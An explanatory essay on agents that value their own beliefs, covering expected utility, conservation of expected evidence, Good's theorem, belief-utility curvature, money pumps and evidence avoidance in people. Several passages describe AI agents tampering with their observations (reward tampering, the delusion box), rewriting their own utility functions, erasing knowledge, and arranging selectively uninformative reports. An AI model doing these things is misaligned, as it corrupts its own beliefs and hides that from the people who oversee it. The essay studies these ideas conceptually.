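# Agents That Care About Their Own Beliefs: Do They Resist Changing Their Minds?

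## What it means to value one's own beliefs and to resist revising them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. The standard theory describes an agent using two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. Credences measure how strongly the agent believes a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Utilities measure how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that each will occur.

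The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a hungry forager who has credence 0.8 that a mushroom is a delicious paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a poisonous death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death −100, and staying hungry −1. Eating the mushroom therefore has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, which is worse than −1, so the forager should leave it alone. The credences enter this sum only as weights, and the sum doesn't include how pleasant it would be to believe that the mushroom is safe.

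An agent of this kind has good reason to want accurate credences, because they lead to better choices. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes a similar standard view in economics, that information is valuable exactly to the extent that it improves decisions. On this view, nobody should turn down free and valid information unless ignorance brings a strategic advantage.

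People care about what they believe, and economists once took this for granted. Molnar and Loewenstein point out in *Thoughts and Players* (2022) that most of the pleasures and pains Jeremy Bentham listed when he introduced the concept of utility were mental, such as those of reputation, memory and expectation. The view that beliefs matter only as inputs to decisions became dominant around the middle of the twentieth century. In his lectures on *Belief-Based Utility* (2018), the economist Matthew Rabin expresses the older idea by changing the utility function from U(c), where c is what happens to a person, to U(c, p), where p is what the person believes. An agent whose utility depends on p might have a motive to protect a belief from the evidence.

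### Why keep beliefs and values apart?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why credences and utilities should be separate at all, a division so familiar that it can seem logically necessary. Part of the question concerns the Independence axiom, which every standard derivation of expected utility needs in some form. The axiom requires that an agent's preferences about what happens in one possible world not depend on what it thinks happens in the others. A common defence is that an agent that violates Independence would accept a series of trades that left it poor. Dai replied that this would happen only if the agent had circular preferences, and that an agent can violate Independence without having any.

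The other part is how to divide a given set of preferences into credences and utilities, since many pairs of the two produce the same choices. In an example from the forum comment *Here, have a mathematical perspective that conflates beliefs and values*, an agent chooses between an apple and a chance of a banana. If it likes bananas twice as much as apples and puts the chance at 50%, it will be indifferent. An agent that likes bananas five times as much as apples and puts the chance at 20% will also be indifferent, so this choice alone can't distinguish the two. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point, about attributing beliefs to language models, that an observer free to choose any utility function can explain any behaviour without supposing that the agent believes anything.

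Commenters on Dai's post offered practical reasons for the usual division. An agent that keeps its credences in one place has only one set of numbers to update when it learns something. People who share starting assumptions can tell each other their conclusions without handing over all the raw evidence. These are reasons of convenience, and they leave Dai's puzzle partly open. Wanting a belief for its own sake can change what an agent chooses, whereas moving numbers between the two columns, as in the fruit case, does not.

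### States, observations and beliefs

A utility function can depend on the state of the world, on what the agent perceives, or on what the agent believes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) illustrate all three with a toy world in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want diamonds in a goal area.

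*Utility over states* depends on how the world is, regardless of what the agent believes. Here it would be the number of diamonds actually in the goal area, minus the number of rocks. *Utility over observations* depends on what the agent perceives, including any reward signal. Here it would be the number of diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, which the agent can raise by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. *Utility over beliefs* depends on the agent's credences or its internal model of the world. Here it would be computed from the agent's running estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that remembers taping up a picture need not believe that the diamond it sees is real, which is why Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), prefers a utility function based on the inferred model to one based on raw observations.

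The distinction between valuing beliefs and valuing states of the world is not perfectly sharp. An agent's memory and brain are part of the world, so a sufficiently detailed utility over states could include them. An agent meets the definition of valuing its own beliefs if its utility changes when a belief changes and everything outside the agent stays the same.

Wanting a proposition to be true is different from wanting to be confident of it. Suppose Anna and Boris have a brother who is missing at sea, and each has credence 1/3 in P, the proposition that he is alive. Anna wants P to be true, so her utility is 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead. Boris wants to be confident that P, so his utility equals his credence in P. Someone offers each of them a free pill that makes the taker certain of P and changes nothing else.

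Anna's expected utility is 1/3 whether or not she takes the pill, because the pill doesn't change her brother's chances. After taking it she would calculate her expected utility as 1, but she has to decide beforehand, using her current credence. The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* states this as a general rule for any agent that cares about the universe and not just about its own experience of success. In a richer story the pill would harm Anna, because she would not pay for a search if she were certain that her brother was safe. Boris's expected utility rises from 1/3 to 1, because the pill gives him exactly what he wants.

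A similar example appears earlier in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls meeting a futurist who predicted pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky would refuse them, because the value of a discovery seems to require both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. One reader doubted that such a pill could work, since the mind would look for the achievement and not find one. That is a fair worry about people, because their beliefs are connected. Boris's pill, for example, would also have to supply a reason for his brother's silence.

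Yudkowsky's mixed view can also be expressed in numbers. Suppose a third sibling, Clara, gets utility equal to her credence in P if the brother is alive, and 0 if he is dead. Her expected utility starts at 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The pill would raise it to 1/3. So would a truthful letter that settles the matter, because she would then be certain of P in exactly the cases where he is alive. Clara therefore cares what she believes but has no reason to prefer the pill to the letter.

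### What evidence can do to a belief

A Bayesian agent revises its credences by a fixed rule. When it learns evidence E, its new credence in P is its old credence that P and E are both true, divided by its old credence in E. Suppose a fishing fleet is about to cross the area where the ship went down. The fleet has a 0.8 chance of reporting a survivor if the brother is alive, and a 0.2 chance of mistakenly reporting one if he is dead. The overall chance of a report is then 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. A report would raise the credence that he is alive from 1/3 to (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 2/3, and no report would lower it to (1/3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 1/9.

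The average of those two credences, weighted by how likely each is, comes to 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/3, which is where the agent began. This is no accident of the numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it in a few lines from the fact that P is true either along with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here H is any hypothesis, and P( ) stands for "the probability of". The left side is the present credence, and the right side is the average of the possible future ones. The simplest case is a decisive test. If the coastguard knows the truth and has put it in a letter, opening the letter has a 1/3 chance of raising the credence to 1 and a 2/3 chance of lowering it to 0, so the average is again 1/3. Yudkowsky takes a historical example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the reasoning of witch-hunters in 1631. They treated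 a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. If both findings would have raised the accusers' confidence, it should have been higher before they looked.

So Boris cannot expect gathering evidence to make him more confident on average. His expected utility is 1/3 whether he opens the letter or leaves it sealed. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, states the general point in *An extended class of utility functions* that if none of the available actions changes the expected value of a term in the utility function, that term does not affect the choice between them. Boris is indifferent to the letter only because his utility increases linearly with his credence. Rabin considers someone who gains less from each further increase in confidence, and who therefore prefers staying at a credence of 0.7 to an even chance of 0.6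 or 0.8. That person would prefer a credence of 0.8 to 0.7, but a Bayesian cannot simply choose to have it.

The rule applies only to propositions whose truth the agent's own action does not affect. If Boris pays for a search that raises his brother's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, his credence legitimately rises too. Rabin gives the example of a holiday that is worth its $10,000 price only if the buyer gets to look forward to it. If she could get a nearly full refund until the day before, she knows she would cancel, so she has nothing to look forward to and does not buy. If there is no refund, buying the holiday makes it true that she will go, so she buys it, believes she will go, and looks forward to the trip.

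The rule's other limit is that it covers only belief changes caused by evidence. The pill is not evidence, and Boris can be quite sure in advance which way it will shift his beliefs. Molnar and Loewenstein observe that changing reality often takes effort, while changing a belief is, at least in principle, trivially easy.

### Four ways of resisting revision

"Resisting revision" can mean several different things, and an agent may have a motive for one of them and none for the rest.

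The mildest form of resistance is declining to look at evidence, as Boris does when he leaves the coastguard's letter sealed. Golman and colleagues call this active avoidance when a person knows that the information exists and would pass it up even if it were free. They include cases where a person directs their attention elsewhere. In experiments that Brock and Balloun published in 1967, people listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one asserting that it does. Someone who avoids evidence in this way may still reason well about the evidence they take in.

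An agent can also corrupt its inputs. Boris bribes a clerk to replace the letter with one that reads "alive". Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. For an agent with utility over observations, the forged signal is enough. But if Boris remembers the bribe, he knows that the letter would read "alive" whatever the truth was. A Bayesian learns nothing from such a letter, so Boris has to forget the forgery to benefit from it.

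Changing or freezing the process that forms beliefs is more fundamental than changing or freezing a single belief. The pill is an example, and so is deliberate forgetting, since memory is part of the process. An agent's predictive model is the part that turns its history of actions and observations into beliefs and forecasts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, sets out formal models of agency in which the model of the world stays fixed and only the belief changes. It concedes in a footnote that this is somewhat unrealistic, because real agents also revise the model. An agent can therefore freeze its model and still change its mind about P every day, as the frozen model prescribes. It might freeze the model out of goal-content integrity, the tendency of a goal-directed agent to keep its present goals from being changed, if those goals are defined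 in terms of the model.

Finally, an agent can have the evidence and refuse the conclusion. The fleet reports nobody, and Boris stays at 1/3 when he should drop to 1/9. Golman and colleagues mention families of people missing in war or abducted by a regime, who often refuse to accept the death despite overwhelming evidence. They also describe an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side rated the study it disagreed with as weaker, and the two sides ended up further apart. That result alone does not show that anyone reasoned badly, because a Bayesian with a strong prior opinion may have grounds to distrust a source that contradicts it. An agent reasons badly when it updates less than its own prior and its own view of the source require.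 A perfect Bayesian could not, by definition, read a letter and fail to update, though it could leave the letter sealed, bribe a clerk or swallow a pill.

### The belief held and the belief warranted

The pill and the forged letter separate what Boris will believe from what he has reason to believe. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* discussed the same distinction. The post advises anyone who can foresee where their own reasoning will lead to adopt the conclusion now. One commenter asked whether you should already believe that the moon is made of green cheese if you know you are about to be forced into a brainwashing machine that will make you believe it. Forgetting raises the same problem, since you can predict that you will have forgotten your new password by next week, but that is no reason to be unsure of it today. Another commenter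 replied that you should believe what the machine will teach you if it persuades you by presenting evidence, but not if it just replaces your brain. A third asked for a precise statement of which changes count as the agent's own.

One way to make it precise is to define two quantities. The *belief held* is the credence an agent will in fact have at a later time, however it came about. The *belief warranted* is the credence that the agent's present model would assign, given everything that will have happened by that later time, including any tampering with the agent itself. For a Bayesian that nobody tampers with, the two are equal. For Boris, starting from 1/3 each time, they can differ widely:

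| What Boris does | Belief held afterwards | Belief warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coastguard's letter sealed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Has a clerk forge a letter reading "alive", then forgets | 1 | 1/3 |
| Swallows the pill | 1 | 1/3 |
| Hears that the fleet saw nobody, and will not budge | 1/3 | 1/9 |

So "Boris wants to be confident that P" is ambiguous. The pill is worth 2/3 to him if his utility depends on the belief he holds, but nothing if it depends on the belief that is warranted, even though he cares only about a belief in both cases. Whether an agent that values its beliefs has a motive to resist revising them often depends on which of the two its utility function uses.

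The agent's present model determines which belief is warranted, and that model may be poor, so the warranted belief may be neither true nor the best available. Suppose Boris later learns a better way of estimating how long people survive in cold water, one that his present model cannot accommodate. His credence will then differ from the one his present model would have assigned, just as it does after he takes the pill. The definition alone gives no way to distinguish this improvement from the damage done by the pill.

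## A man who likes to believe he is attractive

Boris is indifferent to the coastguard's letter because his utility equals his credence. If his utility rose with his credence along a curve, he would have a reason either to open the letter or to leave it sealed, even though neither would help his brother. Readers of LessWrong argued about such curves using a man called Joe, who enjoys believing he is smart and beautiful. In the story, Joe dips his fingers into a stranger's drink at a bar, cracks a piece of her ice between his teeth, and tells her he has broken the ice. She gets away from him, and Joe still believes he is beautiful. The reader who invented him asked why a belief must predict experience to be worth holding if it makes someone happy.

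Some of the answers were practical. If Joe knew how he came across, he might work on his appearance and have more luck. False beliefs also make it harder to tell which other beliefs are worth having. But these drawbacks would not always outweigh Joe's enjoyment of his belief.

One commenter made a stronger claim, that a consistent agent can never gain directly by hiding from the truth. The commenter argued that someone who loses 10 units of utility by being certain of an unpleasant fact must lose 10p by having credence p in it, so hiding from the fact doesn't change the expected loss. A critic replied that it makes sense to block a potential blackmailer's messages, because knowing for certain that you are being blackmailed is more than five times as bad as thinking there is a 0.2 chance of it. But that harm comes from what other people do once they know what you believe, so the commenter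 limited the claim to people like Joe, who get utility from the belief itself. This left open whether Joe's utility has to be linear in his credence.

### The shape of the curve

Let U(p) be the utility that Joe gets from having credence p that he is attractive. His credence is now 1/3, and someone who knows the truth offers to tell him. He has a 1/3 chance of ending up with credence 1 and a 2/3 chance of ending up with credence 0. The offer is worth the expected utility of those two outcomes minus his current utility.

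If U(p) = p², the offer is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 − 1/9 = 2/9, so Joe asks for the truth. If U(p) = p, it is worth 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and Joe is in the same position as Boris. If U(p) is the square root of p, it is worth 1/3 − 0.577, or about −0.244, so Joe refuses to hear the truth. All three versions of Joe would rather be confident than not, and all reason correctly about the evidence.

Weaker evidence has weaker effects in the same direction. Suppose Joe can ask a friend whose opinion is as reliable as the fishing fleet's report. The friend's opinion would then raise Joe's credence to 2/3 with probability 0.4 and lower it to 1/9 with probability 0.6.

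| Joe's utility | Value of hearing the truth | Value of the friend's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| p² | +0.222 | +0.074 |
| p | 0 | 0 |
| √p | −0.244 | −0.051 |

The general rule follows from Jensen's inequality. A function is *convex* if it bends upwards, as p² does, and *concave* if it bends downwards, as √p does. If U is convex, its curve lies on or above the straight line that touches it at Joe's present credence, p. The average of U over Joe's possible later credences is therefore at least the average height of the line over those credences. The average height of a straight line over several points is its height at their average. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of Joe's later credences is p, where the line's height is U(p), his present utility. The evidence therefore cannot lower his expected utility. If U is concave, the line lies on or above the curve, so the evidence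 cannot raise his expected utility.

So an agent with convex utility over its beliefs seeks evidence, an agent with concave utility avoids it, and an agent with linear utility doesn't care. The size of the effect depends on how sharply the curve bends and how widely the evidence spreads the agent's later credences. For U(p) = p², the value of any piece of evidence is exactly the variance of the later credence, which is its average squared distance from the present credence.

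The concave Joe avoids evidence because he loses more from a drop in credence than he gains from an equal rise. He would lose 0.577 if his credence fell from 1/3 to 0 and gain only 0.423 if it rose to 1, although the rise is twice as large. People who put off medical tests because they fear bad news may have preferences of this shape. An agent that values only the accuracy of its credences has convex preferences instead, as the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) notes for a standard family of accuracy measures.

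Many plausible curves bend both ways. The critic in the LessWrong thread thought that Joe's utility might depend only on whether he is confident enough to change how he behaves, in which case it would be flat with a single jump. If the jump is at 1/2, Joe can only gain from evidence when his credence is 1/3, but at 0.6 he can only lose, so he will avoid anything that could take him below 1/2. The same person can therefore be curious about a question at one time and refuse to discuss it later because their credence has changed, even if their values haven't.

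The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave a general treatment of such preferences in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). Their model covers people who care when they learn the result of a lottery, even if they can do nothing with the news. A person's utility today is a function of the utility they expect tomorrow. If that function is convex, they want to know early, and if it is concave, they want to know late. If it is linear, the timing makes no difference to them, and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility theory.

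### Why agents that care about the world want free evidence

An agent with utility over states never has this kind of reason to avoid evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, such an agent can expect to do at least as well if it looks at free evidence before acting. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

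The proof starts from the expected utility of an act A,

EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S) × U(A and S)

where Cr(S) is the agent's credence in the state S. Suppose that without any evidence the agent would choose A*, the act for which this sum is highest. Now let it learn the answer to some question before it chooses. Whatever the answer is, the agent can still choose A*, and it will choose something else only if that looks better in the light of the answer. The average expected utility of A* over all the possible answers is the same as its expected utility at the start, again because later credences average out to present ones. So the agent that learns first gets at least EU(A*). It gets more if any of the possible answers would lead it to a better act.

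The forager with the doubtful mushroom has credence 0.8 that it is safe, and without a test the best choice is to leave it and stay hungry, for a utility of −1. With a free and perfect test, the forager would eat the mushroom only if it was safe, which raises the expected utility from −1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

Good's theorem is a special case of the curvature rule. Let p be the forager's credence that the mushroom is safe. Eating it is worth 101p − 100 and leaving it is worth −1. Both are straight lines in p. The forager takes the better option, so the value of its choice stays at −1 until p reaches about 0.98 and then rises steeply. The maximum of any number of straight lines is convex. An agent that cares only about the world, and not about its own credences, therefore behaves as if it had a convex utility over them.

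Convexity that comes from making decisions is easy to mistake for a taste for knowledge. A LessWrong post defending curved preferences used a game in which the player wins if a second ball matches the colour of the first. A commenter objected that the player has no preference about the first ball's colour and only needs to know what it is. On this view, the player has an ordinary utility over pairs of balls, and knowledge is useful because it helps the player win.

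The proof fails for Joe because it treats U(A and S) as fixed. It assumes that an act has the same utility in a given state whether or not the agent has looked at the evidence, but Joe's utility changes when he looks. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof has to presuppose. The proof also requires that the agent update properly and expect to keep doing so. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, argues that it can be rational to turn down free information if you are unsure how you will react to it. Uncertain evidence is not a problem, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents that never learn anything for certain, such as a forager who glimpses the mushroom in bad light.

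Most people who enjoy a belief also have to act on it, so both kinds of value can apply at once. Suppose the Joe with concave utility is thinking of paying for a modelling portfolio. He would gain 3 units of utility if he is attractive and lose 1 if he is not. If he buys it without knowing, his expected gain is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. If he hears the truth first, he will buy it only if he is attractive, for an expected gain of 1. The truth is therefore worth 2/3 to him as a guide to action, which is more than the 0.244 he would lose in comfort, so he should ask for it. If the stakes were a third as large, the truth would be worth only 0.222 as a guide to action, and he would rather not know. Joe's concave utility over beliefs gives him a reason to avoid evidence, but high enough stakes will outweigh it.

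### The surgeon's money pump

The commenter who defended linear utility did not accept that Joe could be both rational and averse to the truth, and tried to show that anyone with a curved utility could be exploited. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the standard form of this test. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever you have, you would pay a little to swap it for the one you prefer, so a trader can take you through all three and back to the first, charging you for each swap. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many think that being vulnerable to one is a sign of irrational preferences.

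Joe's utility is p², where p is his credence that he is attractive, and he starts out certain that he is unattractive. In the pump, a plastic surgeon offers him an operation that has an even chance of making him attractive and otherwise does nothing. Joe expects it to raise his credence to 1/2, so he will pay up to 0.5² = 0.25 for it, measured in units of utility. The surgeon then offers to operate again if the first operation fails. This upgrade would raise Joe's chance of becoming attractive to 0.75, so he will pay up to another 0.75² − 0.25 = 0.3125 for it.

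Joe buys both, has the operation, and learns that it failed. He is still entitled to another attempt, but his credence is back at 0, where a single operation is worth only 0.25 to him. The surgeon offers him 0.26 to give up the second attempt, and Joe accepts. He paid 0.3125 for the upgrade and sold it for 0.26, so he lost 0.0525 on something he never used. A Joe with U(p) = p would have paid 0.25 for the upgrade and valued the remaining operation at 0.5 after the failure, so he would not have regretted buying it.

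The critic replied that this leaves out what Joe expects to learn. The operation is worth 0.25 to him only if he will never find out whether it worked. If he will find out, he ends up with credence 1 or credence 0, and the operation is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The surgeon's story uses the value for a patient who never learns the result, even though Joe does learn it.

Joe can avoid the loss by anticipating what he will learn. He should expect to find out how the initial operation went, since the surgeon will operate again only if it fails. Suppose he also knows that he would never learn the result of a repeat operation. Then the initial operation with the option of a repeat gives him an even chance of certainty, worth 1, and an even chance of ending up at credence 1/2, worth 0.25, for an average of 0.625. The initial operation alone is worth 0.5, so the upgrade is worth 0.125 to him,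 much less than the 0.3125 he paid in the story. If he pays 0.125 and the surgeon then offers 0.26 to buy back the repeat operation, Joe will collect it half the time, for an average of 0.13, and come out slightly ahead. The original scheme makes money because Joe is wrong about what he will learn, and a trader can profit from anyone who makes that mistake, whatever their preferences.

The defender conceded the point about what Joe expects to learn but still suspected that some other scheme would work. The post with the coloured balls claims instead that no curve leaves an agent open to a guaranteed loss. Its critic complained that it checked only one case, but there is a general argument for an agent like Joe. He rates a plan by finding U for each credence it might leave him with, then averaging these values, weighted by how likely each credence is. This is ordinary expected utility, with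 Joe's final credence counted as part of the outcome. Each plan gets a single number, so his preferences between plans cannot be circular. His later choices will also agree with his earlier plans, as long as he foresees correctly what he will learn.

Joe looks irrational only if the outcomes are described in too little detail. If the only outcomes are "attractive" and "unattractive", he values an even chance of being attractive at 0.25, while Independence requires 0.5. A commenter on *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, a post about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, made a similar point about any plan that leaves people waiting for news. Independence still holds if each outcome is a whole history of the world, including what people knew and when they knew it. *On The Independence Axiom* goes further and argues that even an agent that really does violate Independence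 need not be irrational or exploitable, but defending Joe doesn't require that claim.

The usual case for maximising expected utility assumes that the agent has preferences between arbitrary lotteries over outcomes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this assumption becomes doubtful once an agent may care about anything at all. Joe, whose outcomes include his own beliefs, is an example. He starts with credence 1/3, so no honest evidence could give him an even chance of ending up at 0.8 or 0.9, because the average would be far above 1/3. He might still have a preference about that lottery, but only something like a pill could offer it to him. The axioms therefore give a weaker argument for Joe's way of choosing than for a gambler's, though this applies to the linear Joe as much as to the others.

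### Would Joe rewrite his own utility function?

The defender of linear utility tried again with a more elaborate argument that doesn't involve a surgeon. It was meant to show that an agent that dislikes hearing the truth would choose to give itself linear utility.

Suppose Joe would equally like to believe two propositions, P and Q. He gets utility √p from believing either one with probability p, and his total utility is the sum. He knows that he will later choose between two arrangements. Under the *hidden* arrangement, exactly one of the propositions becomes true and he never learns which. Under the *open* arrangement, one is certain to become true, the other has a 0.16 chance of becoming true, and he learns which is which.

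When Joe chooses, the hidden arrangement will leave him with credence 1/2 in each proposition, for a utility of 2 × √0.5 = 1.414. The open one will leave him with credences of 1 and 0.16, for a utility of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. He will therefore choose the hidden arrangement. He can predict this today, so his credence in each proposition is already 1/2 and his utility is already 1.414.

If Joe could predict that he would choose the open arrangement instead, he would be happier today. His credence in each proposition would be the average of 1 and 0.16, which is 0.58, because he does not yet know which one would become certain. That would give him a utility of 2 × √0.58 = 1.523. An agent with linear utility would choose the open arrangement, since 1.16 is more than 1, so Joe can raise his utility today by rewriting himself to have linear utility. The defender added that the new Joe would not regret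 the change, and concluded that preferences like the old Joe's are inherently unstable.

A critic objected that the new Joe's approval is worth nothing. An agent that rewrote itself to care only about the number of paperclips would also approve of the change afterwards, as would almost any other agent with new goals. Joe should use only his old utility function to decide whether to make the change. The defender answered that the old Joe can gain by becoming linear, but the linear Joe cannot gain by changing back.

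Under the old utility function, the change is a gain of 0.109 in today's utility, but a loss of 0.014 once Joe has learned which proposition is true. Another commenter noticed this gap and asked whether Joe cares about what he believes now, what he will believe later, or his beliefs over his whole life. If only his final beliefs count, he has no reason to rewrite himself. If today's beliefs count as well, he gains by being someone who will choose the open arrangement. But a binding promise to choose it would bring him the same benefit and leave him free to plug his ears on every other occasion. The argument shows only that Joe may want to commit himself to a particular choice, not that he would want to give up his utility function.

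Agents with linear utility avoid this conflict because their expected later credence always equals their present one. The defender eventually suggested that the dispute might reduce to the observation that the time at which a belief counts matters only if utility is non-linear. This is a real difference between linear and non-linear preferences, but it does not make non-linear ones irrational, just as it is not irrational to enjoy looking forward to a holiday.

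The thread calls utilities like √p "superlinear" because the curve lies above the straight line between its two ends. This can be misleading, since the word usually describes functions like p², which grow faster than in proportion and lie below that line. Lying above the line is also a weaker condition than being concave. An agent whose utility meets it would refuse to hear the whole truth, whatever its starting credence, but the condition doesn't determine whether the agent would want hints.

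The same gap undermines the defender's claim that an agent whose curve lies on or below the line can never gain by hiding evidence. Consider an agent that gets a utility of 0 from credences below 1/2, 0.4 from credences of at least 1/2 but less than 1, and 1 from certainty. At credence 1/2, it would welcome the whole truth, because that would raise its expected utility from 0.4 to 0.5. But it would refuse a hint that was equally likely to move its credence to 0.4 or 0.6, because that would lower its expected utility from 0.4 to 0.2.

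### An agent that wants its expectations within a range

Stuart Armstrong describes an agent with a stranger curve in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, which argues against the common view that almost any agent able to modify itself will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. His agent has a utility function over states, but instead of maximising its expected utility, it wants that expectation to lie strictly between 4 and 6, and is equally dissatisfied with anything outside the range. The expectation exists in the agent's head, so this is a preference about beliefs, even though the underlying utility is about the world.

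In Armstrong's example the agent will have to choose between actions that give utilities of 0, 4 and 11. Before it chooses, chance will remove one of the three, each with equal probability, and the agent must take one of the two that remain. It wants a policy, fixed in advance, whose expected utility is in the range. There are eight ways to settle in advance which action to take from each pair, and only two of them succeed. One is this:

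| Actions left | Choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 and 0 | 11 | 11 |

The average is 5, as the agent wants. The other successful policy takes the opposite action each time and also averages 5. Both are circular. The one in the table picks 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, so no maximiser of expected utility could follow it. The six policies that rank the actions consistently all miss the range. For instance, always taking the higher action averages about 8.7, and always taking the lower one averages about 1.3.

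The agent has a reason to rewrite itself because its later self will see the choice differently. Suppose it waits and finds that 0 and 4 are left. Its expected utility can now be at most 4, so it regards all its options as equally bad and might do anything. In the other two cases it could still reach 5, by taking the 11 with probability 1/7 if 4 and 11 are left, or with probability 5/11 if 0 and 11 are left. But if it took the 0 in the first case, its expected utility as seen from the start would be (0 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 3.3, which is out of range. The agent is therefore safer installing the circular policy before it finds out which action has gone. If the utilities had been 0, 5 and 10, it would not have needed to rewrite itself, because it could take the 5 whenever it was available and toss a coin between 0 and 10 otherwise.

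Information can harm this agent if it can't rewrite itself before the information arrives. If it can, it can install an instruction to ignore the information. Otherwise, it may prefer not to learn, or to forget what it knows. If it forgets which action is which, each of the two remaining actions has an expected utility of (0 + 4 + 11) / 3 = 5 by its own estimate, so it can pick either and be satisfied. If it remembers, it may face the hopeless pair. The agent would therefore erase its knowledge of the utilities so that its later self would pick at random.

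Armstrong thinks the design has some intuitive appeal, because a limited target seems to rule out the extreme plans that make maximisers dangerous. But he points out that the agent could still carry out an extreme plan if it mixed in enough deliberate inefficiency to bring its expected utility down to the target. For example, a policy with a 1 in 200 chance of a utility of 1000, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5. One commenter suggested applying the range to actual rather than expected utility, so the agent would try to get a result between 4 and 6. Armstrong replied that this would just be a maximiser with a different utility function. Good's theorem would apply to it, and it would have no reason to forget anything.

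### Playing the variance

Another commenter asked whether the agent could satisfy itself by seeking out evidence for whatever it wanted to believe. Armstrong answered with the example of an agent that wants its credence in some proposition X to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and that could watch a videotape that would settle whether X is true. If its credence is already in that range, it should not watch the tape. If its credence is 0.3, watching the tape would move it to 0 or 1, both outside the range. It might do better to have an idiot watch the tape and describe it vaguely. Armstrong guesses that this could give the agent a 20% chance of ending up in the range, and calls the tactic "playing the variance".

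A carefully designed report would do much better than the idiot. Suppose an assistant watches the tape and reports on it by rules the agent knows. If X is true, the assistant always answers "can't say". If X is false, the assistant says so with probability 5/14 and otherwise answers "can't say". The agent will hear "can't say" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75, and its credence in X will then be 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, just inside the range. The rest of the time it will learn that X is false.

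No honest signal can give the agent more than a 75% chance of ending up at 0.4 or higher. If the chance were 80%, for example, its average later credence would be at least 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than the 0.3 it started with. At 75%, the likely rise of 0.1 and the unlikely fall of 0.3 balance exactly, since 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3. Conservation of expected evidence therefore limits how often the agent can succeed, but the agent can usually still find evidence that will probably move its credence the way it wants, provided it accepts a small chance of a large move the other way.

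The agent's bias is in which reports it asks for. The assistant never lies, and the agent draws the correct conclusion from everything it hears, so someone who looked only at how the agent updates its beliefs would find nothing wrong. They would see the bias only by looking at the questions the agent has arranged for the assistant not to answer.

### What the curve cannot settle

The commenter who had asked about seeking out evidence then suggested a cruder method, in which the agent modifies itself to trust a news source that always favours the conclusion it wants, and then reads the news. Armstrong replied that the agent has to decide on this change while it is still unbiased, so conservation of expected evidence still applies. This is correct for his agent, because it judges a plan by what it expects now, and it knows now that the trust would be misplaced. But an agent whose utility depends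 on the credence it will later hold could know that the news source is unreliable and still want to be fooled by it.

The curvature rule covers only the choice of evidence, because it depends on later credences averaging out to the present one. Boris's pill breaks that condition. Offered a pill that would make him certain he is attractive, Joe would gain U(1) − U(1/3), which is positive for any utility that rises with confidence:

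| Joe's utility | Value of hearing the truth | Value of the pill |
|---|---|---|
| p² | +0.222 | +0.889 |
| p | 0 | +0.667 |
| √p | −0.244 | +0.423 |

With linear utility, Joe has no motive to avoid evidence, but he still has a strong motive to take the pill. The Joe with convex utility is the most eager of the three to hear the truth and also the most willing to take a pill that deceives him. As with Boris, the pill would be worth nothing to Joe, whatever his utility curve, if he valued the belief that is warranted.

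## People who avoid medical tests and believe what comforts them

Boris and Joe are invented, but many real people behave as if they cared about their own beliefs. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) collects examples from medicine. When researchers offered high-risk patients a free, anonymous test for genetic susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer, 40% declined. In a similar study of a type of colon cancer, 57% chose not to learn their results. Across 12 studies of women with symptoms of breast cancer, 34% waited at least three months before seeking help. Some thought the symptoms were harmless, but others knew they should see a doctor and were afraid to go.

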